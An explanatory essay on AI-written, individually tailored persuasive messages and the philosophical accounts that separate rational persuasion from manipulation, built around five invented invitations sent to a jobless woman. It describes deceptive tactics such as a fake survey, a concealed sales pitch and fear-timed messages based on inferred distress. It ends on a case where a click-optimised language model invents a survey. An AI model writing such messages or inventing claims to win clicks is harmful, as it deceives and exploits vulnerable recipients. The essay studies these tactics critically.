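# AI-Tailored Persuasive Messages and the Line Between Invitation and Manipulation

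## A tailored invitation and the terms needed to judge it

AI-tailored persuasive messages are texts that an AI system writes for one recipient or a narrow group to change what they believe or do. Marketing emails, fundraising appeals, phishing emails and the replies of sales chatbots can all be examples. The sender is the person or organization the message is sent for. Senders tailored messages to their audiences long before AI, but a person had to write each version, which kept the number of versions small. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make personal messages cheap to produce in bulk, as *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of chatbot persuasion, observes.

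Much of this influence is harmless, and some of it helps people, but people can also use the same tools to manipulate others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, notes that researchers disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

### One invitation, five versions

Suppose that Maya, an invented person, has just lost her job. A training firm wants her to come to a free evening talk on changing careers. At the end of the talk it will sell a twelve-week course that costs $4,000. It could send her any of these messages:

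1. "Free talk on changing careers, Thursday at 7 p.m. We'll cover how to pick a new field and what retraining involves. In the last twenty minutes we'll offer our own course, which costs $4,000."
2. "You told us you'd like to work in health care. Our free talk on Thursday at 7 p.m. covers how people move into it from other jobs. In the last twenty minutes we'll offer our own course, which costs $4,000." (Maya ticked "health care" on the firm's sign-up form.)
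3. "We asked 600 people who changed careers what helped them most. The top answer was not a new qualification. Find out what it was at our free talk, Thursday at 7 p.m. In the last twenty minutes we'll offer our own course, which costs $4,000." (The firm did run this survey, and the speaker will give the answer.)
4. "We asked 600 people who changed careers what helped them most. The top answer was not a new qualification. Find out what it was at our free talk, Thursday at 7 p.m." (There was no survey, and the message leaves out the sale.)
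5. "Awake again, worrying about the rent? We asked 600 people who changed careers what helped them most. The top answer was not a new qualification. Find out what it was at our free talk, Thursday at 7 p.m." (Software has inferred from Maya's posts that she is frightened about money, and the firm sends the message at 1 a.m. Again there was no survey, and the message leaves out the sale.)

The hook in version 3 opens a curiosity gap, the distance the recipient feels between what a message reveals and what it hints at but withholds. The US media site Upworthy made the technique famous. According to *When curiosity gaps backfire*, one of its founders' first successes was changing a video's caption from "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This ...". The video drew 17 million views.

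Versions 3 and 4 use the same hook, word for word. Nobody could tell which hook is honest by reading it, because that depends on whether the firm ran a survey. Version 4 also hides the sale, which is a separate fault, since a message could have either the fake survey or the hidden sale without the other.

### Writing and testing the message

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce, translate or summarise text. In pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of building one, the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by training it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples, or by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they dislike. A sender that can do its own post-training can also base the rewards on recipients' clicks.

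The firm doesn't have to train a model, though. It can give an existing model a prompt, which is the input the model responds to. A prompt for version 2 might contain a description of the talk, Maya's tick next to "health care", and an instruction to write three sentences that mention the price of the course. If the firm instead tells the model not to mention the course, the invitation will hide the sale. Version 5 requires more data about Maya but no more skill from the firm.

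The firm can run an A/B test to find out which wording draws more people. It sends different versions to randomly chosen recipients and compares their responses. *A/B Testing* (2023), a review of the research literature, describes such tests as controlled experiments on the users of a running system. Messages are usually compared by click-through rate, the share of people shown a message who click on it. Suppose the firm sends each version to 10,000 people, and 150 click on version 1 while 210 click on version 3. The rates are 1.5% and 2.1%. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance in about one in 700 tests. With only 200 people in each group, similar rates would mean three clicks against four, a difference too small to show which version works better.

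Rates as low as these are realistic. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains the records of 32,487 A/B tests that Upworthy ran on its headlines and images between January 2013 and April 2015. The tests produced 8,182,674 clicks from 538,272,878 impressions (one reader's browser receiving one version), a click-through rate of about 1.5%. Some versions appeared at the bottom of a page, so the rate counts some readers who never scrolled far enough to see them. For about six months, a fault probably kept the site from assigning versions properly at random.

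Upworthy's tests also had no neutral headline for comparison. Editors wrote the four or five most enticing versions they could think of and tested them against each other, which could rank those versions but couldn't show how many readers a plain headline would have drawn. Tests of individually written messages are even harder to interpret. If every recipient of version 2 gets a text built around a different interest, hardly any two people see the same words, so the firm is comparing two sets of instructions to the model rather than two messages.

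### Tailoring to a group, to a person and in conversation

Tailoring means fitting a message to what the sender knows or infers about one recipient or a narrow group. Writers in health communication, where much of the older research comes from, often call it "targeting" when the message fits a subgroup and reserve "tailoring" for individuals, as *Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication* does. This report uses the broader sense because AI systems do both and the difference is one of degree.

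Tailoring to a group needs only a shared characteristic. For example, the firm could send everyone who lost a job at Maya's old employer an invitation that mentions the closure. Tailoring to a person's data uses something about Maya herself, and it can be shallow or deep. *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* contrasts messages that merely signal relevance, by including the user's name or announcing that the information is "especially designed for you", with messages whose content differs, such as arguments for eating fruit sent only to people who say they eat none. The source of the data also matters. Maya told the firm about the interest it uses in version 2, but not about the distress it uses in version 5, which she may not know anyone could infer.

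In a live conversation, the sender can tailor its messages as it goes. If Maya writes back that she can't afford a course, a chatbot can bring up instalments in its next reply. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that such exchanges carry a new kind of risk because the system can adjust its tactics to each reply, it can persuade a person in steps too small to notice, and no human reviews most of what it writes.

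But a conversation can be persuasive without much personal data. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a large British experiment, tested three ways of giving chatbots information about the participants, and none added more than one percentage point to the shift in attitudes.

### Three questions about one message

Discussions of AI persuasion often fail to distinguish whether a message works, manipulates or harms. A message works if it leads the recipient to do or believe something she otherwise would not. Whether it manipulates her depends on how it influences her, and whether it harms her depends on how she fares afterwards.

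Whether a message manipulates, whether it works and whether it harms its target are separate questions. If Maya deletes version 5 unread, the firm has tried to manipulate her and failed. If version 2 brings her to the talk and she buys the course with full information, the message has worked without manipulating her, but she may still lose $4,000 on training that doesn't help her. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who, for good reasons, agrees to feed a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. If version 4 brings Maya to the talk and she buys the course and finds a job she loves, most people would still think that the firm had wronged her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) notes that manipulation sometimes benefits its target and that few philosophers hold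 that it is wrong only when it harms.

The word "harm" can blur the last two questions. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish "process harm", the injury to a person's capacity to decide for herself, from "outcome harm", the damage that follows if the influence succeeds and leads her to act against her own interest. By their definition, manipulation always involves process harm, so every manipulative message is harmful in that sense. "Harm" without "process" before it is clearer if it refers only to bad outcomes.

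### Rational persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Rational persuasion gives the recipient reasons she can inspect and reject. Version 1 is a straightforward case, and so is version 2, since Maya's interest in health care is relevant to whether the talk is worth an evening of her time. El-Sayed and colleagues see little wrong with personalisation in itself, and they regard fitting arguments to the listener as part of good persuasion. They add that personalisation can make manipulation more effective, for instance when a sender aims frightening messages at an anxious person.

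Coercion, at the other extreme, leaves the recipient no reasonable option but to comply, usually because of a threat. It would be coercion, or close to it, if a benefits office told Maya that it would stop her payments unless she attended the talk. None of the five versions is close to coercion.

Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable. The last condition is needed because much ordinary influence is neither rational nor coercive and bothers nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dressing up for a job interview, which creates an impression without giving much evidence of what the person is like from day to day. Philosophers disagree about whether the fault in manipulation lies in trickery, pressure, concealment or something else.

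By this rough standard, versions 4 and 5 are manipulative. Version 4 leads Maya to expect an answer that doesn't exist and hides why the firm wants her there. Version 5 does the same, and the firm chose its timing and wording because she is frightened. Version 3 is harder to classify. Maya knows about the sale, and the talk will give her what the message promises, so she has a real offer to consider. But the firm could have put the survey's answer in the message, and it withheld the answer to make her want it.

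Writers also use the word "persuasion" differently. Akbulut and colleagues include manipulation in it, whereas Simon (2026) contrasts the two in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. The phrase "rational persuasion" avoids the confusion.

### Which evidence answers which question

Randomised comparisons are the best evidence on whether a message works, provided they measure the outcome that matters. An A/B test on clicks shows what makes people click. The Upworthy archive contains no sales data, and a firm that looked only at clicks wouldn't know whether a hook had attracted buyers or people who left annoyed. Laboratory experiments can measure beliefs directly, typically by asking participants how far they agree with a statement before and after reading a message or talking to a chatbot. However, those participants are paid for their attention. Outside the laboratory,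 a sender has to get people's attention first, which Simon considers the harder part, and recipients may also hear from competing sources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly treats the laboratory evidence that AI can change beliefs as substantial and the evidence from real-world settings as limited.

None of this settles whether a message manipulates. If version 4 beat version 3 in an A/B test, the firm would learn that the invitation does better with the sale left out, but the click-through rates would not show that version 4 misleads people. Experiments on belief have a similar gap. Akbulut and colleagues called one of their measures "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because participants who changed their minds may have been responding to honest arguments in the same conversation. To judge manipulation, an investigator has to examine the message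 itself, the facts behind it and what the recipient understood. Researchers can count manipulative tactics in transcripts or audit the messages that a deployed app sends, but they first need to define what counts as manipulation, which requires philosophical argument.

Evidence of harm must come from what happens to people later, and it is the hardest of the three to get. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically inflict real harm on participants, so experiments substitute small stakes. Fraud reports and incident databases record real losses, but they seldom show how common those losses are or whether the victim would have fallen for a message written without AI. Many victims are also too embarrassed to report what happened.

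## Philosophical arguments on what separates persuasion from manipulation

Philosophers mostly test a definition of manipulation against examples. A definition fails if it excludes something that nearly everyone would call manipulation or includes something innocent. Every definition so far has met at least one of these objections. The main accounts are still useful for judging messages like Maya's, because each identifies a different fault that a message can have.

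### Bypassing reason

Rational persuasion works through the recipient's judgement, so it is natural to suppose that manipulation bypasses it. Subliminal advertising, as popularly imagined, would be the clearest case. A message flashes by too quickly for viewers to notice, and they want a Coke without having considered whether to have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that this would be manipulation if it worked, but doubts that it does.

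Very little manipulation bypasses reasoning altogether, though. People who flatter, exaggerate or use guilt leave their targets thinking, and often need them to. Maya would consider version 4 before deciding whether to go. If manipulation had to bypass her reasoning, a fake survey and a concealed sale wouldn't count as manipulation.

A looser version of the account defines manipulation as bringing non-rational influences into a person's thinking. This is far too broad. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking can move a smoker who learns nothing new from them, and a parent who asks a child "how would you feel if she did that to you?" appeals to feeling at least as much as to fact. Few people would call either manipulative. A defender can plausibly reply that emotion is often part of good reasoning, as when someone is angry at an injustice. But the defender then has to say which emotional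 appeals are manipulative, which is more or less the question the account was supposed to answer.

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, considers the compromise view that a manipulator either bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. He defines these as the abilities to revise beliefs logically, to weigh options by one's own values, and to act on the result. A manipulator can subvert them by inducing a state of mind that interferes with them. In one of Gorin's examples, officials use a compliant press to frighten the public before introducing a security bill that will consolidate their own power.

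A manipulator can also exploit an existing flaw in someone's reasoning. Gorin imagines a doctor who doesn't want to give a scarce treatment to a ninety-year-old patient who is demanding it. He tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients who receive it do not survive, instead of saying that 90% do, and she turns it down. Her decision depends on the wording rather than the odds, even though nothing has clouded her mind.

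This is the most promising form of the bypassing account. It covers version 4, in which the firm gives Maya false information to reason from, and version 5, in which the firm adds fear. But Gorin presents it in order to reject it, and his examples also count against the trickery account.

### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) define manipulation as hidden influence, or "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". They count an influence as hidden if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

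The political theorist Alan Ware proposed an earlier version of this idea in 1981, which *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) sets out as four conditions. First, the manipulator changes what the target values or chooses, or her reasons for choosing it. Second, he does this by restricting or structuring her alternatives, for instance by withholding information. Third, she doesn't know, or doesn't understand, how he is affecting her choice. Fourth, a person in his position would normally bear moral responsibility for the results. In 2005, Alan Strudler offered a simpler test, under which a scheme is manipulative if it works only because the target is unaware of it. He did not consider this a full account of manipulation. Version 4 meets his test because its hook would stop working on Maya if she learned that there was no survey.

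The account also explains how manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) point out in *Online manipulation* that persuasion and coercion both happen in the open, since the listener has to see an argument or a threat for it to work. The account also fits tailored messages. In version 5, Maya sees a question about the rent, but she doesn't see that software has read her posts or that the firm timed the message to match.

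Guilt trips and nagging pose a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. In *You’re Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill imagines that Janice has booked a trip to Brazil, but her father thinks she should save the money. Over a weekend he tells her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice may understand what he is doing as he does it and still give in. Nagging could hardly work if the target didn't notice it. A teenager who pesters a parent for a new phone hides neither the pestering nor its purpose, and people commonly call that manipulation too.

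The teenager is also a counterexample to the view, which Radim Bělohrad and Gregory Whitfield have each defended, that manipulators need to hide only their intent. Whitfield sometimes requires only that manipulators be able to plausibly deny their intentions. Noggle asks to whom the denial must be plausible, and how plausible.

Jongepier and Klenk list other replies open to someone who holds that manipulation must be hidden. One is that overt pressure is coercion rather than manipulation, but Janice could still have got on the plane. Another is that manipulators only have to try to hide what they are doing, not succeed. This accounts for the clumsy advertiser whose tricks everybody sees through, but not for the teenager, who isn't trying to hide anything.

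A better reply, at least for advertising, distinguishes knowing about an influence in the abstract from noticing it at the time. Someone on a first date may know that the other person is being charming on purpose and fall for it anyway. Maya could know that firms analyse people's posts and still not think of it at 1 a.m. So concealment may explain much of what is wrong with version 5, even if some manipulators don't need to conceal anything. Jongepier and Klenk suggest that both sides could at least agree that people are easier to manipulate when they don't know it is happening.

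### Trickery

Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulation resembles deception but can target desires and emotions as well as beliefs. In a passage that Barnhill quotes, he describes the manipulator as adjusting these three "psychological levers". In his view, each lever has an ideal setting. People should attend to beliefs that are true and relevant, want what they believe they have most reason to want, and feel emotions that draw their attention to what matters most. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move a lever away from the setting that they, the manipulator, think is right for the target. The standard example is Shakespeare's Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy.

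This account usefully separates manipulative appeals to emotion from innocent ones. In another of Barnhill's stories, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and her father tells her repeatedly that it was wrong and that she should give it back. She feels very guilty and returns it. He makes her feel guilty in both stories, but he thinks she deserves to feel guilty about the theft and not about the holiday, so only the holiday story involves manipulation. Noggle likewise sees no manipulation in describing starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves. He calls this "non-rational counselling".

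Because the standard is the manipulator's own, a fanatic who frightens people with what he sincerely believes doesn't manipulate them. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, names the approach after this feature. Other trickery theorists hold that the belief or emotion must actually be faulty, whatever the sender thinks. The difference matters for commercial messages, which seldom have a single author. Noggle himself later noted that dozens of people may work on one campaign advertisement, and asked whose opinion of its reasons determines whether it is manipulative. At the training firm, a copywriter may think that version 3 oversells the survey while her manager thinks it is fair.

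Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's account but finds it too broad. In one of her fictional cases, an adviser persuades President George W. Bush to support some policies by telling him that they will help him get re-elected. If Bush agrees for that reason, he is being more selfish than the adviser thinks he ought to be, and so falls short of an ideal. Yet the adviser has only told him something about his own interests, and Barnhill doesn't think this is manipulation.

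Barnhill therefore adds the condition that the target must fall short of an ideal in a way that typically goes against a person's self-interest, or is likely to in the circumstances. She doesn't require that the target actually end up worse off, because a nurse who flirts with a stubborn heart patient until he takes his medicine manipulates him and does him good. This case still meets her condition because letting a flirtation settle a medical question is usually a bad idea.

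Barnhill also thinks that merely lying to someone isn't manipulation, though she admits that excluding lies may look ad hoc. On her view, version 4 is manipulative because of how the firm uses its lie about a survey. The firm uses the lie to rouse a curiosity in Maya that it knows it can't satisfy, and uses that curiosity to bring her to a sales pitch.

Pressure is as much a problem for the trickery account as it is for the hidden-influence account. A teenager can nag a parent without causing a false belief or an unfitting emotion. And if a friend will sulk for a week unless you do as he asks, you have a real reason to do it, as Jongepier and Klenk observe of emotional blackmail.

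### Good reasons offered insincerely

Claudia Mills, another trickery theorist, holds that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones and care only about which reasons work. Gorin sees a tension between these two claims, because people who care only about what works will use good reasons whenever those work better.

Gorin gives two examples. In one, a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. To win her trust, he spends those months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments. Then he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie. In the other, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming but knows she can't win on it. She argues persuasively for whatever other policies are popular, wins, and pushes through emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that we may suppose the popular policies were also the right ones.

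The friend and the voters reason well from good reasons to sensible conclusions. Nobody has bypassed or subverted their reason or tried to push their beliefs away from the truth. Yet the man seems to have manipulated his friend, and the candidate her voters. The training firm could do something similar by emailing Maya honest, useful careers advice every week for three months, purely so that she would believe version 4 when it came. Anyone who examined those emails one at a time would find nothing wrong with them.

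A trickery theorist can answer that Maya does have one false belief, about why the firm is being so helpful. That seems right, but it places the fault in the firm's concealed motive rather than in the reasons. The theorist then has to explain the case of the teenager, who has no concealed motive.

Gorin's argument also raises a problem for A/B testing. A firm that chooses its wording by click-through rate alone is judging reasons purely by their effect, which is what Mills says manipulators do. Even if the honest wording wins, the firm would have given recipients bad reasons if those had drawn more clicks. Michael Klenk bases his account of manipulation on this kind of carelessness.

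### Pressure

Some philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion, such as nagging or emotional blackmail. In an early example from 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is the best course, but he agrees because he feels intimidated and wants a good relationship with her. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward. On this view, manipulation involves more pressure than rational persuasion and less than coercion.

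Pressure explains Janice's holiday and the teenager's phone, but not Iago, who tricks Othello without pressuring him, or version 4, which Maya can delete without consequence. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure accept this and claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate people.

Pressure that falls short of coercion may not always be manipulation. Barnhill describes two shoppers who grab the same $10 coat. One glares and tells the other to let go or be sorry. The other doesn't believe the threat but feels intimidated and lets go. Barnhill would call this intimidation, which she thinks is different from manipulation. One response is to add that manipulators must direct their pressure at some weakness in the target, as Joel Rudinow did in a 1978 definition that also covers deception.

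### Combined accounts and doubts about definition

Rudinow defines a manipulator as someone who influences others by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This definition handles most of the examples that simpler accounts get wrong, but it doesn't explain what deception and pressure have in common that makes both manipulation. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation combines elements of deception and coercion. That seems too narrow, since a group of teenagers can press a friend to smoke without telling him anything false.

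In a 2025 book, Noggle argues that all forms of manipulation get people to make mistakes. A trick produces a mistaken belief or an unfitting emotion. Pressure produces a mistaken choice, because the target gives in against her own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. This fits a parent who buys his child a phone to get some peace, knowing that he shouldn't. It fits emotional blackmail less well, since giving in to a sulking friend can be sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the claim about akrasia as the part of the theory that still needs to be established.

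Shlomo Cohen, whose book on the subject also came out in 2025, thinks that no definition of this kind can succeed. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation tends to involve features such as deceptiveness, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses, but that none of them is necessary or sufficient. Cohen agrees, and unifies the features with the image of operating a person like a mechanism. An influence fits this image better if, for example, it exploits a psychological vulnerability, lacks transparency or has effects the target doesn't want. Cohen sees no sharp boundary, and he thinks that a good deal of manipulation isn't bad, such as calming someone's insecurities so that a conversation can go smoothly. The Journal of Practical Ethics scheduled an issue of four articles by Noggle and Cohen for September 2026.

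Some writers doubt that manipulation needs an exact definition. Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough to identify the forms governments should regulate.

### Verdicts on the five invitations

Version 5 repeats the fake survey and the hidden sale from version 4, so if version 4 is manipulative under a given account, version 5 is too. The last column of the table therefore covers only the line about the rent, the inference behind it and the 1 a.m. timing, which are new in version 5.

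| Account | Versions 1 and 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | What version 5 adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or subverting reason | No | Only if every non-rational pull counts | Yes | Yes, if fear clouds her judgement |
| Hidden influence | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trickery | No | Only if the firm thinks the answer isn't worth the fuss | Yes | Only if the firm wants her more afraid than it thinks she should be |
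| Trickery with Barnhill's condition | No | Only if the firm also expects her curiosity to cost her | Yes | Probably, since acting on panic usually costs people |
| Pressure | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Deception or playing on a weakness | No | Only if the firm sees her curiosity as a weakness | Yes | Yes |
| Cluster of features | Far from a clear case | In between | Close to a clear case | Closer still |

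Version 2 uses Maya's data, but it begins "You told us", so she can see where the firm got the information. Like El-Sayed and colleagues, Jongepier and Klenk don't regard personalisation as manipulative in itself.

Version 4 counts as manipulation under every account except pressure, because the firm has hidden the sale, planted a false belief and given Maya a bad basis for her decision. The exception matters little, since hardly anyone offers pressure as a complete definition of manipulation.

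There is no such agreement about version 3. On the trickery account, the answer depends on what the firm believes about the survey result. If the firm believes the result is worth an evening of Maya's time, it is raising her curiosity to about the right level. If it knows the result is a platitude, it is trying to make her want it more than it deserves. Two firms could therefore send her the same message, and only one of them would be manipulating her. Under Barnhill's condition, the answer also depends on what Maya is likely to lose. An evening spent satisfying her curiosity is a small loss, but an evening that ends in a $4,000 offer to someone out of work may not be.

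The additions in version 5 raise a similar difficulty. The firm could say that Maya has every reason to worry about the rent, and that a talk on changing careers might help. If it sincerely thought so, mentioning the rent would be closer to Noggle's counselling than to manipulation. The hour is harder to defend, because a firm that wanted Maya to give the rent its proper weight could write to her at lunchtime. It is hard to see why it would choose 1 a.m. except to catch her when fear crowds out everything else. Under the hidden-influence account, we don't have to guess what the firm believes, because Maya doesn't know why the message arrived when it did and would struggle to find out.

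The firm may also be pressuring her, though this is less clear. It threatens nothing, and it didn't cause her money troubles. But Michael Kligman and Charles Culver describe manipulative pressure as something a person applies, in a calculated way, to whatever seems manipulable in the target's motivation, and version 5 fits that description.

### Withheld answers and invented answers

A curiosity gap makes Maya want the answer, and if there is an answer, going to the talk is a reasonable way to get it. Two of Barnhill's cases help show when such a want misleads people. A bakery puts fresh cookies in an open window, and the smell draws in passers-by, who buy some. A homeowner bakes cookies before an open house so that the smell will make visitors more inclined to make an offer. Barnhill counts only the homeowner as manipulative, because the smell is an acceptable reason to buy cookies but a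 poor reason to buy a house.

By the same reasoning, curiosity about the survey is an acceptable motive for attending a talk that reveals the result, but a poor one for buying a twelve-week course. If the firm is counting on the excitement to carry over into the last twenty minutes, version 3 starts to resemble the open house. Maya at least knows the price before she sets out, so she has a chance to decide separately whether to attend and whether to buy.

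Maya can see from "Find out what it was" that the firm is holding something back, so version 3 isn't a case of hidden influence. The firm also puts little pressure on her. Not knowing the answer may mildly annoy her, but she can put up with that.

Detective novelists also withhold answers, and even lay false trails, yet hardly anybody objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions playing on the emotions in drama and misdirection in games as things that may not be wrong, even if they are manipulation. Readers of a detective novel know that the author is withholding the murderer's name, and they get it at the end. Maya likewise knows that version 3 is withholding something, and she gets it at the end. But the novel's readers chose it for the suspense, while Maya only wanted help with changing careers. That makes version 3 less considerate than the novel, but it isn't enough to make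 it manipulative on most of the accounts.

Version 4 is more like a detective novel with no last chapter, sold as if it were complete. The firm's openness about withholding something doesn't help, because it has nothing to withhold. Maya would still believe that it did even if the message mentioned the sale. That false belief matters on the trickery account. If manipulation is hidden influence, it also matters that she couldn't easily discover her mistake before Thursday. And however carefully she reasons about the invitation, she is considering an offer that doesn't exist.

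Some cases fall in between, where an answer exists but is much duller than the message implies. If the top answer in a real survey was "talking to friends", the firm may have promised too much, even though it invented nothing.

### Frames that nobody can avoid

A firm that tailors its messages might object that every message influences its reader. Some defenders of nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented that steer people without forcing them, argue similarly. A surgeon has to state the odds of an operation as a chance of survival or of death, and even one who gives both figures has to put one first. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. If people can't avoid framing a choice, the argument goes, picking the frame on purpose can't be manipulative.

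The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that although people can't help exerting some non-rational influence on one another, it doesn't follow that they may choose a frame for its non-rational pull. It gives the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. Jones deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes, to make the rival late. He can't excuse this by saying that some bumping was inevitable.

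This reply doesn't make every deliberate choice of frame manipulative. A surgeon, for example, might choose the wording that patients understand best. The training firm had to send its message at some hour and begin with some sentence. In version 1 it put the talk before the course, which may have drawn a few more people than the reverse order. But having to choose an hour didn't entitle the firm to choose the one when Maya would be most afraid. The argument doesn't apply to the missing survey answer in version 3, because the firm could have told her.

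## Philosophical arguments on aroused desire and on influence without intent

An exact definition of manipulation would still leave open whether a sender does anything wrong simply by making a person want something. Economists and philosophers were arguing about this decades before software could write advertisements.

### Advertising and the creation of desire

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his 1958 book *The Affluent Society*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that producers create many of the wants they satisfy. He imagined a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts, chamber pots or orange squash. If the demons came uninvited, the effort to supply him would deserve applause. But if the man had raised the demons himself, and his shopping stirred them up, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons.

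Galbraith argued that a society can't justify producing more by pointing to wants that production itself creates. According to Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith*, he allowed that there may still be an "admirable case" for satisfying wants with frivolous or even immoral origins. So his argument about economic priorities doesn't show that an advertiser wrongs the person who ends up wanting orange squash.

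Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that people learn nearly all their wants from others, including the desire for music, art and knowledge. The philosopher Robert Arrington agreed in *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982), and concluded that a desire is a person's own if the person accepts it, wherever it came from. He borrowed Harry Frankfurt's idea of a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires. A kleptomaniac wants to steal but also wants to be rid of that urge, so the urge isn't truly his own. If a man sees a commercial for hair dye, suddenly wants to look young again and is happy to want it, the desire is his own. Arrington thought that most desires aroused by advertising were like this, and gave as evidence that he often bought the same product again without regret.

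Arrington also denied that advertisers usually control their customers. He held that controlling someone requires intending to bring about every condition still needed for that person to act. Advertisers mostly take desires people already have, such as a wish for youth or adventure, and link them to a product. He admitted exceptions, such as a person who buys a sports car knowing his family will go short of food.

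Roger Crisp, in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987), thought these standards far too low. He did not object on this score to an advertisement that tells readers about a jacket they then decide they like. He objected to subliminal messages, endless repetition and "puffery", which links a product with unconscious desires for power, wealth or sex. Many people have a strong second-order desire not to be manipulated in such ways without their knowledge and for no good reason. Crisp argued that repeat purchases don't show that they accept the result, since a very successful manipulator would get them too.

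Crisp challenged Arrington's account of control with a thought experiment in which an evil genius has put electrodes in Crisp's brain and makes him dance a jig by linking the dance to his unconscious desire for power. The genius didn't create that desire, but he plainly controls Crisp.

In 1984, Tom Beauchamp placed manipulation on a continuum between persuasion and coercion. *Irrational Advertising and Moral Autonomy* notes that he counted deception as a form of manipulation. If he is right, an advertiser can manipulate people without controlling them in Arrington's demanding sense.

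Arrington and Crisp both discussed a New Jersey cinema that was said to have sold more ice cream by flashing messages too briefly for anyone to notice. Aylsworth points out in *Autonomy and Manipulation* that the experiment was a hoax. Michael Phillips, in *Ethics and Manipulation in Advertising* (1997), grants that manipulative advertising would probably be unethical if it worked as its critics say, but concludes from a large body of research that they greatly overestimate advertising's power.

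Phillips's evidence weakens the charge that advertisers control people's lives. It is less reassuring about tailored messages, because a technique that has little effect on an audience as a whole may still strongly influence a few people, and a sender that tailors its messages is looking for those people.

### Desires people would keep and desires they would disown

A message can appeal to a desire, make it more vivid or produce one that the recipient would disown. Version 2 appeals to an interest that Maya told the firm about. Appealing to an existing desire is usually innocent, but Crisp gives an exception: the manager of a liquor store puts up an informative billboard opposite a rehabilitation centre for alcoholics. The billboard needn't say anything false or create a new desire. A natural explanation of why it is wrong is that it appeals to a desire its readers are trying to lose. Software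 that looks for whatever predicts a click could easily do the same, since cravings also predict clicks.

Version 5's line about the rent makes an existing worry more vivid. As in Noggle's account, whether that is objectionable depends largely on proportion.

The firm might produce a desire that Maya would disown by spending weeks showing her pictures of graduates whom former colleagues now admire. She comes to want the course and sincerely says she wants it for the training. If she learned that she mainly wanted to be admired, she might be embarrassed and drop the idea. Arrington would agree that such a desire isn't truly hers. He and Crisp disagree about how often advertising produces such desires, and neither offers much evidence.

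Eric Cave calls influence that engages unconscious motives "motive manipulation". He contrasts these motives with "concerns", the things a person consciously favours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he doesn't claim all manipulation works this way. He is right not to, because Maya is conscious of her fear in version 5.

Motive manipulation may not always be wrong, either. Aylsworth imagines Ricardo, who tells a news site that he wants to read a wider range of views but keeps returning to the same few partisan outlets. The site shows him advertisements that subtly suggest reading widely will make him sexier. He starts reading more widely, but believes he does so simply because he enjoys the articles. If he found out, he might be annoyed, or he might be grateful that the site had helped him do what he said he wanted.

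Sarah Buss argues that the duty not to manipulate has little to do with autonomy. Manipulators don't take away their targets' power to choose, she says, and usually depend on it. She also argues that an autonomous person would not reject all such influence, because manipulation and deception are common in human relationships and often harmless or even valuable. Her best-known example is romantic love, which people often, and perhaps necessarily, cultivate through behaviour that counts as manipulation.

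One reply is that people need true beliefs to achieve the ends they have chosen, so deceiving them reduces their autonomy even if they still make the choice. Another is that the manipulation people welcome in courtship isn't the wrongful kind. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a particular relationship, which helps explain why the same behaviour might be acceptable from a lover but not from a firm. Someone on a date expects some mystery and flattery, whereas Maya gave the firm her details so that it could tell her about careers.

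### Manipulation that nobody intended

Suppose the training firm has a language model write hundreds of invitations and automatically sends whichever gets the most clicks. The model makes up a survey in one of them, and that one gets the most clicks. Maya receives version 4, but nobody decided to deceive her.

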